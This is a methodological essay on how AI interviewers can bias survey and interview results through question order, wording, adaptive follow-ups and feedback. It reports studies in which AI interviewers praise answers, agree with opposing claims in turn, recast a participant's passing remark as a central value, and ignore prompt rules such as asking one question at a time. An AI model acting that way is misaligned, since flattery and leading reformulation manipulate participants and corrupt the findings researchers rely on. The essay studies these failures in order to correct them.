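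The usual explanation is that the second question invokes a norm of evenhandedness by reminding people that the two sides are rivals and that it would be unfair to treat them differently. If so, the effect should appear only where people already favour one side. Stark and colleagues could test this in 11 samples. In seven, one side initially had more support, and in six of those the less popular side gained support when its question came second. In the other four, order made no difference. In the United States the effect was still present in 2014, at about five percentage points for each question.

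Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the reporters experiment with 36 samples and 6,344 participants. The American version used North Korea as the other country, and the effect appeared again. Across the 13 effects they tested, the size of a result depended far more on which effect was being tested than on which sample took part. Research teams outside the United States chose a rival country that suited local opinion, so most participants probably favoured one side. This may explain why the results seem to conflict with the differences between countries in the union experiment. An order effect measured in one country may therefore be a poor guide to another where people see the two topics differently, which matters for a study with participants in 159 countries.

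### Assimilation and contrast

An earlier question can move a later answer towards what the earlier question brought to mind (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). For example, assimilation occurred when support for communist reporters rose towards support for American ones.

A standard example of contrast comes from a 1979 experiment in which Americans were asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. When this question came first, 61% said yes. The share fell to 48% when it followed a question about abortion in the case of a likely serious birth defect. Order did not affect answers to the birth defect question. One explanation is that a birth defect seemed such a strong reason for abortion that not wanting more children seemed weak by comparison. Another is that people who had already answered the birth defect question took the question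 about the married woman to exclude such cases.

Stark and colleagues found the drop in every country except Japan, although in one of their two American samples it could have been due to chance. The drop ranged from 3 points in Sweden to 21 in Germany. People in Denmark, Norway and Sweden considered the two reasons about equally good when each question came first, which should have left nothing to contrast or exclude. The drop occurred there anyway, so both explanations are at best incomplete.

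Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed in 1992 that the direction of a question-order effect depends on how people relate the two questions. If people see the subject of the earlier question as part of what the later one is about, they include it in their answer, which produces assimilation. If they see it as a separate case, or as something they have already covered, they leave it out or use it as a standard of comparison, which produces contrast.

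By this account, people's answers to a general question can shift toward their answers to a specific one asked just before it, an effect called assimilation. In a 1991 experiment, Schwarz, Fritz Strack and Hans-Peter Mai had 100 people rate their satisfaction with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.67 when the relationship question came first and 0.32 when the general question came first. People seemed to give their relationship more weight in judging their life as a whole when they had just been thinking about it.

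*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) reports a failed replication of this result with 7,460 participants. The correlation was 0.38 when the relationship question came first and 0.44 when the general question came first. Earlier tasks in the same session might have disturbed the effect, but the correlation was 0.41 in both orders among the 470 people at sites where these questions came before any other task.

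Anthropic's interview also moves from a specific question (the last use of a chatbot) to a general one (one wish for anything at all), so the failure weakens the case for expecting the opening question to affect the wish. But rating one's life on a scale is easier than naming a wish, and someone who has to come up with an answer from scratch may rely more on the opening question. Only an experiment that varies the opening question could show how often this happens.

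### Small changes in wording

A wording effect is a change in answers caused by rewording a question without intending to change its meaning. Researchers usually measure it with a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of a sample get different versions of the question.

In 1941 Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans said no when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. The two answers are logically equivalent. Klein and colleagues replicated the difference in their 36 samples and found it was larger than in the original. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Schwarz suggested in 1986 that people without strong views say no to both questions because they want neither to approve of such speeches nor to act against them. An AI interviewer that asks one person what AI "should not be allowed" to do and another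 what they would "forbid" could record a difference in tolerance where none exists.

The choice of noun can strongly affect answers. Kenneth Rasinski reported in 1989 that, in several years of the US General Social Survey, 20% to 25% of respondents said the country spent too little on "welfare", while 63% to 65% said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". The survey has kept both versions, and the gap has lasted for decades. Gregory Huber and Celia Paris found in 2013 that the two phrases bring different programmes to mind for many people, so part of the gap may come from a difference in meaning that the question writers did not intend. A model that paraphrases a question can make the same kind of change without anyone noticing.

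Providing a list of answers has effects of a similar size. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who collected many of these experiments in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, asked Americans what is most important for preparing children for life. When a list included "to think for themselves", 61.5% chose it. Without a list, only 4.6% gave an answer in that category.

Schuman and Presser also tested the effect of offering a middle answer, such as leaving a law as it is. This typically increased the share who gave that answer by 10 to 20 points, and usually left the balance between the two sides about the same. Many people who would take the middle position do not volunteer it unless the question offers it. If an interviewer asks whether AI makes someone hopeful or worried, people who are neither may pick a side.

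Despite these effects, fixed questionnaires can be reliable for comparisons. Stark and colleagues compared countries' answers under the two question orders and found correlations between 0.91 and 0.99 for the four questions. Order changed the percentages but barely changed how countries compared, because people in every country got the same two versions.

### A different questionnaire for every person

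An AI interviewer chooses each follow-up question based on what the person has just said. Early answers therefore influence the final result partly by determining which questions come later.

Suppose a nurse cares equally about her patients and about time with her children. The interviewer asks what she last used a chatbot for. She had it tidy up her shift notes that morning, so paperwork is on her mind, and she wishes for AI to take it over. When the interviewer asks what she would do with the time, she says she would sit with frightened patients. The next two follow-ups ask for an example and why those moments matter, so the model that summarises the interview concludes that she values attentive care at work.

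The other nurse had used the chatbot to plan a birthday party. She wishes for something to run the household, and when the interviewer asks what that would give her, she describes an evening with her children without a to-do list in her head. The follow-up questions stay on her family, and the summary states that she values being present for the people she loves. Both nurses answered honestly and each follow-up was reasonable, but if they had swapped chatbot tasks that morning, they might well have ended up with each other's statements.

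A simple model shows what this does to the results of a large study. Suppose that everyone holds both values equally, and that the summary names just one of them. Let *f* be the share of people whose first answer concerns work, and *q* the probability that the final statement names whichever value came up first. The share of people recorded as valuing work most is

fq + (1 − f)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(f − ½)(q − ½)

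If people value work and one other thing equally, a fair study would record work as the main value for half of them. But if the opening question makes 80% of people start with work, and the final statement follows the first answer 80% of the time, the study would record work for 68%. It would also give different statements to two people with identical values 44% of the time.

The formula gives the right share if either *f* or *q* is one half. If first answers were balanced, the total would be correct, but each person's statement would still depend on what happened to come up first. An interviewer that gave both values an equal chance, however the conversation began, would remove the first answer's influence.

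Order effects can also distort comparisons between groups. If employees started with work 80% of the time and retired people 50% of the time, the study would record that 68% of employees and 50% of retired people value work most, even though the two groups hold the same values. The order effect creates this difference rather than cancelling out, because the two groups tend to get different follow-ups.

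Good probing may limit the damage. If the interviewer keeps asking for the reasons behind an answer, both nurses might eventually say they want to give their full attention to people who depend on them. Many of Anthropic's participants moved on from productivity in this way, so first answers do not fully determine final ones. Researchers could estimate *q* by randomly varying the opening question and counting how often the topic it raises is still present in the final statement.

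### Core questions written afresh

Some systems also let the model write the core questions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), 46 adults typed their answers to a one-hour interview by a DeepSeek model. The prompt fixed ten topics, such as fears, coping with stress, and conflicts between values. For each person, the model wrote a new question on every topic, with instructions to ask for concrete stories. It then asked three to five follow-ups.

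Su and colleagues checked the consistency of 440 core questions from 44 interviews using an embedding model, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They compared the questions by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when they are unrelated. Questions on the same topic for different people had an average similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.34 for questions on different topics. An automatic test matched all ten questions to their intended topics in 41 of the 44 interviews.

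These figures are good evidence that nearly everyone got questions on the same ten topics. They also show that changing the interviewing model had a small effect. The provider withdrew DeepSeek-R1 between the two rounds of the study, and a newer version replaced it. Questions on the same topic had a similarity of about 0.64 within each round but 0.57 between rounds, so the new model kept to the topics but worded its questions somewhat differently.

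Similarity between two questions, however high, cannot show whether the differences in wording changed the answers. A question about forbidding speeches against democracy shares its topic and most of its words with one about allowing them, so an embedding model would probably rate the two as very similar, yet Rugg's results for them were 16 points apart. Very different questions, such as one about a conflict at work and one about a conflict at home, can also lead a person to describe the same value.

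The answers in this study also can't show how much the wording mattered. Almost every version of a question went to a single person, so nobody can tell whether an unusual answer came from the person or the wording. Researchers could instead have the model write five versions of each question in advance and give each version to a random fifth of the participants. Comparing the five groups' average answers would show how much the wording mattered.

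The interviewer in this study wrote its core questions before the person had said anything. Differences in wording between participants therefore could not depend on their answers, so they mostly add random error rather than bias. Anthropic's interviewer reworded a core question to fit earlier answers, adding a phrase about "true collaboration". Such rewording is riskier because people with different views then get systematically different questions.

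### Whether open questions avoid the problem

Supporters of AI interviews can reply that many of these experiments used fixed answer options, and that open questions avoid the priming such options cause. Wuttke and colleagues argue that a list of answers can introduce ideas people had not considered, and so alter the opinions the survey is supposed to measure. In an open interview, people decide for themselves which considerations to raise.

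There is good evidence that the answer options in a question can affect what people say. In 1987, Schuman and Scott reported an experiment that asked people to name the most important problem facing the United States. When the question was open, about 2% named one of four rarely mentioned problems. When the question listed those four and invited people to name another if they preferred, 60% chose one of the four. The range of a scale can also affect answers. A project with 36 samples repeated an experiment that asked people how much television they watched. As in the original, fewer people reported more than two and a half hours a day when that was the top of the scale than when it was the bottom.

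Open questions miss some of what people care about. Few parents would deny that children should learn to think for themselves, but only 4.6% of Schuman and Presser's respondents mentioned it when asked an open question. Open questions measure how many people think of a value unprompted, and closed questions measure how many pick it from a particular list, so neither measures how many people hold it. Without a list to remind them of other possibilities, people may also rely more on whatever an earlier question brought to mind. Removing the answer options could therefore reduce one kind of priming while leaving more room for question-order effects.

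The wording of open questions can also affect answers, as the phrase "for you" in Anthropic's magic-wand question suggests. A follow-up that mentions possible reasons works much like a short list of answer choices.

Wuttke and colleagues tried to keep the start of their interviews neutral. The interviewer reminded people that there were no right or wrong answers, then asked a very broad question about migration before anything more specific. This at least prevents a narrow question from setting the theme. However, everyone had the conversation before filling in the questionnaire, so the order could partly explain differences between their answers in each.

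Schuman and Presser wanted both open and closed questions. In a passage quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, they accept that many studies can rely on closed questions but call the "total elimination of open questions" a serious mistake. They especially recommend asking "why" after an important closed question. In 1966, Schuman had proposed that interviewers do this with a random selection of closed answers to save money. An AI interviewer makes it affordable to ask everyone. Asking the open question first, then the closed one, then "why" would show what people raise unprompted and how they respond to a common list.

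### Randomising and fixing the questions

Researchers can randomise the order of topics for each participant. Order would still affect people's answers, but the researchers could measure the effect. In a study like Anthropic's, half the participants could discuss their fears before their hopes, and the other half could discuss their hopes first. With 40,000 people in each half, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.35 percentage points, so researchers could detect a one-point shift most of the time. With 1,000 participants in total, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if it were about nine points or more. Averaging the two halves makes the result less dependent on one sequence, but it does not remove order effects, because every interview has an order.

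Randomising the order of questions can reduce an interview's depth, because good interviews build on earlier answers. Anthropic's interviewer asks about a step towards the vision the person has just described, so that question cannot come first. Researchers can only reorder topics that do not depend on each other. Some people may also say less about their fears if asked about them at the start, before they are used to the interviewer.

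Split-ballot wording places almost no burden on individual participants, since each has one normal conversation. But it divides the sample and tests only the versions that researchers thought to include. A design from Indiana University (2023) gives everyone both versions instead. Respondents say in which circumstances abortion should be legal and in which it should be illegal; 1,106 people got the "legal" questions first and 1,098 got the "illegal" ones first. Researchers can then compare each person's answers to the two versions, but the first set of answers may affect the second, and in an interview the repetition would leave less time for probing.

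If a model codes entire transcripts, the wording of a question could influence how the model classifies the answer, as well as the answer itself. Researchers can check for this by having the model code some answers with and without the question.

The most direct way to limit wording effects is to ask the core questions verbatim and let the model improvise only the probes. Instructing the model to do this may not be enough, so having ordinary software display the question is safer. The platform described in *AInterviewer* lets researchers require this for any core question. They can also have a model check whether the person has already answered the question, and reword it if so.

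The platform separates two kinds of rewording. The model can add a transition, such as "Let's talk more about your use of AI at work", without changing the question's content. It can also build earlier answers into the question, so someone who mentioned writing is asked about specific writing tasks. Only the transition keeps the question the same for everyone. The platform can also automatically assign participants to versions with different wording or order, which makes the experiments above easier to run.

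An interviewer who asks a question verbatim can seem inattentive if the person has just answered it, and repeating the same wording does not help someone who misunderstands it. The question must also be translated for participants who speak other languages. Letting the model improvise follow-up questions restores much of the lost flexibility, but it also keeps the path dependence. A compromise is to ask everyone the same follow-up question on each core topic before the model improvises. In the nurses example, the interviewer could ask both nurses what matters to them outside the area they have just discussed.

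Su and colleagues provide some evidence on how much depth fixed follow-ups would lose. In the second round of their study, 26 people answered both the model's own follow-ups and four fixed ones, such as a request to describe a time they broke a rule they usually follow. Another model used the transcripts to predict how each person would respond to 25 moral and practical dilemmas. It was right 40% of the time with the improvised follow-ups and 39% with the fixed ones, but guessing the other participants' most common answer was right 43% of the time. Neither set of transcripts improved on that guess, so the near tie does not prove that fixed follow-ups are just as good.

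The improvised questions revealed more about personality than the fixed ones. The model made two guesses at each person's Myers-Briggs type, a popular but crude classification. At least one guess matched the person's own report for 65% of people with the improvised follow-ups, 46% with the fixed ones, and 42% with the core questions alone. The sample was small, and people wrote less in reply to the fixed questions, which came at the end of the session. If the difference is real, researchers who use only fixed follow-ups would learn less about each person, though their results would be easier to compare.

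## How follow-up questions and comments can steer an answer

Even when software displays all the core questions word for word, the model writes the follow-up questions and comments between them. People read or hear these just before they give their next answer, so a comment that seems merely friendly can affect what they say.

### The parts of an interviewer's turn

An interviewer's turn, which is everything they say between two answers, can have up to five parts: an acknowledgement, a paraphrase of the answer, an evaluation of it, a probe, and the next core question. Survey organisations train human interviewers to follow set rules for these parts. *General Interviewing Techniques* (Schaeffer, Dykema and colleagues, 2020) lists the main ones, adapted from Fowler and Mangione's 1990 book.

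Interviewers may acknowledge an answer as long as their feedback is neutral. A "thank you" after every answer does little harm, but feedback that follows only some answers can work like a reward. In *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, Verplanck applied conditioning, the training of behaviour through rewards, to ordinary conversation. People stated opinions more often when the other speaker agreed with or paraphrased them. Stating opinions more often is very different from changing them, but the effect could still show up in an interview that records what people dwell on.

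A paraphrase can steer an answer because it keeps some parts, drops others and rewords the rest, and the person then replies to the new version. People may also accept a wrong paraphrase, just as they often accepted unlikely readings of survey questions in an experiment by Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*. In standardised interviewing, the interviewer records an opinion in the respondent's own words without summarising it. Qualitative interviewers have more freedom and often restate an answer to show that they have understood it. Wuttke and colleagues told their German interviewer to repeat key points occasionally as a check.

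Interviewers should not judge the content of an answer or volunteer their own views. Praise breaks this rule because it suggests what the interviewer thinks. In *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others’ attitudes*, Ostrom and Goldstein describe an experiment in which an interviewer said "good" after answers on one side of an issue. People thought the interviewer favoured that side, whatever they had heard beforehand about the interviewer's views. Anyone who wants to please the interviewer then knows which answers to give. Wuttke and colleagues banned remarks such as "that is an important thought" from their interviews. Their model could say "I understand", "thank you" or "I have noted that", or give no acknowledgement.

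When an answer to an open question is inadequate, trained interviewers repeat the question or use a stock probe, such as "How do you mean that?", "Tell me more about that" or "Anything else?" These let the respondent decide what to talk about. A probe written for a particular answer can be more relevant, but it can also contain an assumption. For example, "What would that free you up to do?" implies that the person wants to be freed from something. On the platform described in *AInterviewer*, the model can reword or replace the example probes that researchers supply, so the researchers can't know in advance what it will ask.

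The turn ends with the next core question, which interviewers should read exactly as worded. A model may add a second or third question to it. Many people will answer only one, and which one they answer can depend on the order of the questions.

### A voice interviewer, turn by turn

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, classified all 428 turns that a voice model produced in 15 interviews. They connected a June 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o voice model to an interview outline and a short prompt to see how such a model behaves with little tuning. In the prompt, they told the model to ask one question at a time and to build on the answers. Students at an American university talked with it for 15 to 30 minutes about how they used AI, in their studies and elsewhere, and about AI and jobs.

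Two researchers developed the categories from the transcripts, coded every turn and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Type of turn | Number | Share of all turns |
|---|---|---|
| Open question that advances the outline | 128 | 29.9% |
| Acknowledgement only | 116 | 27.1% |
| Two or more questions in one turn | 66 | 15.4% |
| Other | 52 | 12.1% |
| Paraphrase of the previous answer | 30 | 7.0% |
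| Probe for an example or detail | 21 | 4.9% |
| Scripted change of topic | 15 | 3.5% |

Of the 230 turns that contained a question, 28.7% contained several, despite the instruction. Participants often answered only the first, so the interviews missed information that the outline called for.

Probes made up only 4.9% of turns, or 9.1% of turns with a question. The real figure may be higher, because each turn received a single code, and a turn with several questions was coded as a multiple-question turn even if one of them was a probe. If all 66 of those turns included a probe, the share would be about 20%. An interviewer that seldom probes has fewer chances to lead people with probes, but it also leaves many first answers as they are, including those that the opening question happened to bring to mind.

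The categories did not cover evaluation, so Zhang and colleagues describe it from excerpts without counting it. In one interview, a student said that AI could produce data and simulate tasks for training new employees. The model praised the student's contribution, calling these "great examples". It then endorsed a position by saying that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes" and improve accuracy, although the student had mentioned neither speed nor accuracy. When the model then asked about downsides, the student said that AI would change some jobs in ways that might not benefit companies or the job market, and the model replied, "you're right". Within two turns, it had supported claims both for and against AI at work. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model often praised the person and endorsed the claim in the same turn.

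A model that agrees with everybody does not push all participants in one direction, but it can make each person more confident in a view they were still forming. It also puts new material into the conversation. An analyst who searches the student's transcript for hopes about speed would find one, but it came from the interviewer.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model keep encouraging people, but praise their effort and detail without judging their positions. Some students felt less need to elaborate for a machine, and praise is one of the few ways to keep them talking. Praising effort and detail is a sensible compromise for many interviews, but it has a weakness when the subject is values. A model that praises long, reflective answers and passes over short, practical ones still shows people what sort of answer to give.

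The study covers only one voice model with one prompt and 15 mostly young students, recruited through the researchers' own networks and personal referrals. The team did not calculate a reliability coefficient, so readers cannot tell how often the coders initially disagreed about what counts as a probe. Zhang and colleagues treat the scarcity of probes as a tendency and the percentages as a snapshot of one model version. They did not test whether an endorsement changed the next answer. The model broke a rule about the number of questions, but the instructions they quote contain no rule against praise, so the results do not show how well it would have followed a ban on evaluation.

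### One participant's transcript

The published transcript in *anthropic research subject #80,508* shows similar habits in a text interview from Anthropic's December 2025 study. When the interviewing model asked what AI should free them up to do, the participant said they wanted to be "the conductor of the symphony". The model used the word "conductor" six times in the interview, and the participant used it only that once.

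| The model's words | How they could steer | A neutral alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "That's a powerful image" | Praise for a comparison, which encourages more of the same | "Thank you." |
| "the conductor and composer" | Reformulation that adds a role the participant had not mentioned | "You mentioned a conductor. How do you mean that?" |
| "staying in the conductor role" | Borrowed metaphor, used to frame a question about a coding tool | "What happened when you used it?" |
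| "that sense of control that's so central to your vision" | Reformulation that turns a remark into a central value | "You said you felt in control. Tell me more about that." |
| "losing your sense of self" | Reformulation that makes a bad experience sound graver | "Thank you for telling me. Is there more you would like to say about it?" |

The model's treatment of control matters most for a study of values. The participant said of a coding tool's planning mode, "I always feel like I'm in control", and did not use the word again in the interview. In its next turn, the model called this sense of control "really important" to the participant. It later described control as "so central", and its first closing summary described someone who "maintains control and quality throughout the process". Control may well be a deeply held value for the participant, who also asked what the point of being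 there was for someone who isn't driving the conversation. But the model had already called control central by then, and the transcript cannot show how strongly the participant would have expressed the value if it hadn't.

The model also followed up on only half of an answer. The participant disliked tools that rewrite people's prompts, but added that rewriting can "be good when done well". The model restated this as a contrast between AI that helpfully interprets a request and AI that overrides it, then asked only why the overriding felt wrong. A more neutral question would have kept the concession: "You said rewriting can be good when done well. What makes the difference?" The answer might have revealed a more precise value than a general wish for control.

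Participants can resist a suggestion. Near the end of the interview, the participant described how a chatbot had worsened a period of stress, and the model asked whether designers should build AI systems differently to avoid such harm. The participant replied that the problem called for a change in society and culture more than a change in the product. Someone with a less settled opinion might have listed a few design changes, and the transcript would have shown support for them.

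A single transcript shows that something can happen, but not how often. This participant writes fluently, builds technology for a living and chose to publish the conversation. The model may have praised less, or borrowed fewer metaphors, in interviews with people who gave brief answers. Three months later the participant still wanted to be "the conductor". This could reflect a stable value, or a phrase the participant remembered because it kept coming up in the interview.

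### Asking why something matters

The model also kept asking about meaning. It asked what about the conductor's role "matters to you", what creating the final sound would "represent", and what it would mean for the participant's "work or identity" if being specific stopped mattering. The model introduced the word "identity". Market researchers call this technique laddering. They ask "why" about each answer, moving from a product's features to its consequences and then to personal values.

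According to Anthropic, many participants shifted from talking about productivity to talking about life outside work because the interviewer asked what realising their vision would enable. In Anthropic's words, automating e-mails "became, in actuality, a desire to spend more time with family." An office worker in Colombia, for example, said that being more efficient had made it possible to cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. Anthropic does not quantify this shift.

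The phrase "in actuality" implies that the later answer is the true one, and there are reasons to believe it is. People often name a means before the end it serves, and few want automated e-mail for its own sake. The probe may also have corrected a distortion caused by the opening question about chatbot use. It also didn't push everyone the same way, since work-related "professional excellence" was still the largest category, at 19%.

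The question could also have determined what form of answer was acceptable. Someone who has just wished for productivity and is asked what it would enable can hardly reply "productivity". They have to name a further goal, and time with family is one that nobody will challenge. Even the largest work category has this form, since Anthropic describes it as having AI handle routine tasks so that people can focus on more valuable ones. People may naturally think about their wishes this way, but an interviewer that keeps asking what a wish would free them to do would produce the same pattern.

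An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would recruit people whose first wish is to be more productive and ask a randomly chosen group of them what being more productive would enable. The others would get the same number of neutral probes, such as "Tell me more about that", so that everyone had a similar chance to elaborate. The fixed follow-ups in the study by Su and colleagues served a similar purpose. A few weeks later, everyone would choose between two AI tools, one that makes their work more interesting and one that lets them go home an hour earlier.

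If asking what the wish would enable uncovers a value that people already hold, those who respond by talking about family should choose the shorter day more often than those who keep talking about work. If the question only suggests what form an answer should take, both should choose it about equally often. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 50% would require about 390 people who talk about family and 390 who keep talking about work. Comparing everyone asked this question with the neutrally probed participants would show whether the question also changed people's choices, since random assignment should otherwise make those two groups choose the shorter day about equally often.

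A third version of the probe would test the effect of the wording more directly by asking what greater productivity would let people achieve at work. If most people asked this version ended with a professional ambition, and most people asked the original question ended with family, the final answer would depend heavily on how the interviewer asked. Both values could still be real, as in the example of the two nurses.

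### How well models recognise interviewers' mistakes

An AI interviewer could avoid some of these problems if models can recognise bad interviewing. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) tested this with GPT-4o in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, using interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. They drew on earlier research to list 14 common mistakes, such as asking a vague question or accepting an unclear answer. GPT-4o and an experienced analyst each judged 30 questions against all 14 mistakes, so each made 420 judgements.

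The analyst and GPT-4o agreed 81% of the time, compared with about 52% expected by chance. If we treat the analyst's judgments as correct, GPT-4o caught 72% of the mistakes and raised a false alarm in 14% of the other cases. High agreement can hide a complete failure to detect a rare mistake. The analyst judged that 5 of the 30 questions did not suit the person who had to answer them, and GPT-4o flagged none of those 5. They still agreed on this 83% of the time, because neither found this problem in the other 25 questions.

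Shen and colleagues then compared questions that GPT-4o and the analyst had written to avoid a particular mistake. Raters preferred GPT-4o's question in 87 of 128 pairs (68%). The prompt told GPT-4o which mistake to avoid, but in a real interview it has to avoid every kind of mistake at once while keeping the conversation going.

None of the 14 mistakes was praising an answer or leading the person towards one. A question can be clear, relevant and informative and still suggest its own answer, so we can learn little about steering from these results. They also come from an August 2024 model, and newer ones may do better. *InterviewPlayground* covers more of the problem. It includes a model that counts the leading questions in a transcript, defined as turns that suggest a desired answer, contain an assumption or steer the participant. It counts encouraging remarks separately.

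### Why a prompt does not enforce neutrality

Researchers usually try to prevent steering by adding rules to the interviewer's prompt. These rules make some words less likely but not impossible, because the model's output also depends on its training, and developers train chat assistants to be warm and helpful. The conversation so far also affects each turn, so a model that has already praised two answers is more likely to praise the next one.

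In the interviews by Zhang and colleagues, the model broke the simple rule "Ask one question at a time" in more than a quarter of the turns that contained a question. "Be neutral" is harder to follow because it requires a judgement about what each remark implies. A list of banned and permitted phrases, like the one Wuttke and colleagues wrote, is more precise but cannot cover everything a model might say. German participants rated their interviewer favourably for impartiality, but these ratings do not show whether it kept to the list, since people may not notice praise as a form of bias. None of the 15 students described the voice model's evaluations as disruptive, although one said that it "spun its own, I guess, bias".

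Even rare lapses become numerous over many interviews. If a model broke a neutrality rule in 2% of its turns, an interview with 28 turns, the average in the study with students, would have a 43% chance of containing at least one lapse. 80,000 such interviews would contain about 45,000 lapses. These lapses would bias the results if the model more readily praised some kinds of answer, such as those about family or personal growth.

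Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, also doubt that prompting is enough to make a model interview well. Their concern is the balance between covering the planned topics and following up on new ones. They built a system that plans ahead by simulating possible continuations of the conversation and choosing those with the highest value of

U = αC − βL + γE

where *C* measures how well the answers cover the planned topics, *L* is the burden of the questions on the participant, and *E* measures coverage of relevant themes that the participant brings up. The researchers set the weights α, β and γ.

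This formula does not penalise steering. A leading question that draws a full answer scores as well as a neutral one, and perhaps better if it gets the answer sooner. Anugraha and colleagues note that researchers could add other terms, such as for clarity or rapport. A penalty −δS, where *S* is the number of turns that praise an answer or lead the participant, would discourage such turns, but the system would need a way to detect them.

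### Checking each turn before it is sent

Zhang and colleagues propose checking every drafted question before the interviewer asks it. The check would test whether the draft contains only one question and whether it deepens the previous answer. It would not require access to the model's internals, so researchers could use it with a commercial model.

The same approach could check that the interviewer stays neutral. The interviewer drafts its turn, and simple software rejects drafts with several question marks or banned phrases. A second model then answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the draft evaluates the participant's answer, whether it attributes to them anything they did not say, and whether its question assumes a particular answer. If the draft fails, the interviewer gets the reason and tries once more. If that also fails, the software sends a stock probe such as "Tell me more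 about that."

A short extract of the conversation would often be enough for the checker to judge a draft, since Shen and colleagues found that 98% of follow-up questions in their interviews depended on no more than four earlier turns. But to detect a borrowed metaphor, the checker needs the whole transcript, so that it can establish whether "conductor" was the participant's word and how often the interviewer has already repeated it.

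A checker also makes mistakes. Suppose that 20% of drafts break a rule, that second drafts are no better than first ones, and that the checker has the same error rates as GPT-4o in Shen and colleagues' experiment. It would reject about 26% of drafts, some of them wrongly, and reduce the share of turns that break a rule from 20% to about 7%. The remaining errors would be the ones the checker is worst at detecting. If the same model drafts and checks the turns, it may approve "That's a powerful image" for the same reason it wrote it, so a different model or a fixed list of phrases offers better protection.

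The price is delay. If drafting takes *d* seconds, checking takes *c* seconds and the check rejects a share *f* of drafts, the average wait is

(1 + f)(d + c)

As an illustration, if drafting took 1.5 seconds and checking took half a second, with 26% of drafts rejected, people would wait 2.5 seconds on average and 4 seconds at most. Few people would mind this in a text chat. The extra wait would be more noticeable in a voice interview, because an interviewer without a check can start speaking before it has composed the whole turn. Long pauses already made some of the students unsure whether the system was still running.

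To avoid such pauses, Zhang and colleagues suggest running the check while the participant is talking. That works for core questions and stock probes, which the system can prepare early, but less well for a comment on the answer, because the most important part may come last. *SparkMe* similarly plans the direction of the conversation in the background every few turns, leaving only note-taking and writing the next question for each turn. A voice interviewer could also say a neutral "thank you" while the check finishes.

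A person can do the checking instead. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o suggest one to three follow-up questions at a time during practice interviews. A researcher decided whether to ask one, and could edit it first. Some of the 17 participating interviewers worried that watching the suggestions would distract an interviewer from the interviewee. Nobody could approve every turn of 80,508 interviews, but reviewers could read a random sample of the turns that an automatic checker had passed to estimate how much steering it misses.

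## Whether the interview changes the values it records

An interviewer that avoids praise and leading questions can still affect the answers, because it asks people to think about things they may never have put into words. If thinking about these things changes what people say, even a neutral interview alters the values it records. Whether that counts as an error depends on what a person's values are like before the interview.

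### Stored values and constructed answers

On one account, people already have a ranking of what matters to them, and an interview records it, accurately or not. Research reviewed in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) suggests that this ranking usually changes only gradually, over years. Such a ranking would also explain why the interviews about share ownership could predict people's later choices.

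The other account is that people construct an answer when someone asks. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people base their opinions on whichever considerations are most recent and accessible in memory, which would help explain why the order of questions can change people's answers.

Some of the best evidence that values are partly constructed comes from Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*. They suspected that people rarely question their values and so have few arguments for them. In their experiments, asking people to analyse their reasons for particular values changed those values, but only when the researchers had not supplied supporting arguments. An interviewer who asks why something matters is making the same kind of request.

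The two accounts are compatible if people have lasting tendencies but settle on a particular answer in the moment. They still differ on what counts as a "true" answer. If values are stored, the true answer is the one the person held before the interview, and any change is an error. If people construct their answers, a quick reply and a considered one may both be genuine, and researchers have to decide which they want. A company that wants to know how people will react to a new feature might prefer the quick reply. A company writing long-term rules for its models has more reason to want the considered one, provided the interviewer did not supply it.

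### The Ohio State and Houston experiment

Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, tested directly whether an AI interview changes opinions. Most of them work at Ohio State University or the University of Houston, and one works for CloudResearch, which makes the interviewing platform they used. In December 2024 they recruited 2,243 US adults for a survey on two issues. One closed question asked whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally if they meet certain requirements, and the other asked whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the country. Both had seven answer options. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions:

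- the closed questions only;
- each closed question, then "Why do you hold this position on this issue?";
- each closed question, then an AI interview about the answer;
- an AI interview on each issue, then the closed question;
- the AI interviews only.

The prompt told the interviewer to find out people's specific reasons and how strongly they held their opinions, asking at most three follow-up questions, one at a time. It also said, "Don't ask leading questions, let participants spontaneously tell you what they think". But it told the interviewer to assess whether people were open to counter-arguments, which is hard to do without hinting at some.

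The interviewer broke at least one instruction in about half of the interviews, nearly always by asking two questions at once. A language model that checked the transcripts flagged the interviewer for correcting the participant in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back in about 5%. The researchers read the flagged passages and found that many labelled as pushback were requests for examples or added details about the topic. Open argument was therefore rare, and any effect on opinions probably came mostly from ordinary questioning.

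After the interview section, everyone answered some questions about personality and politics, then the two closed questions, which most people had already answered once. The researchers measured polarisation as the later answer's distance from the midpoint of the scale minus the earlier answer's distance. Someone who moved from "agree" to "strongly agree" scored +1, and someone who moved from "agree" to "somewhat agree" scored −1. The table compares two groups with the people who got only the closed questions and gives 95% intervals in brackets.

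| Difference from closed questions only | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, after fixed "why" | +6 points (2 to 11) | +3 points (−1 to 7) |
| Changed their answer, after AI interview | +13 points (9 to 18) | +8 points (4 to 11) |
| Polarisation, after fixed "why" | +0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | +0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) |
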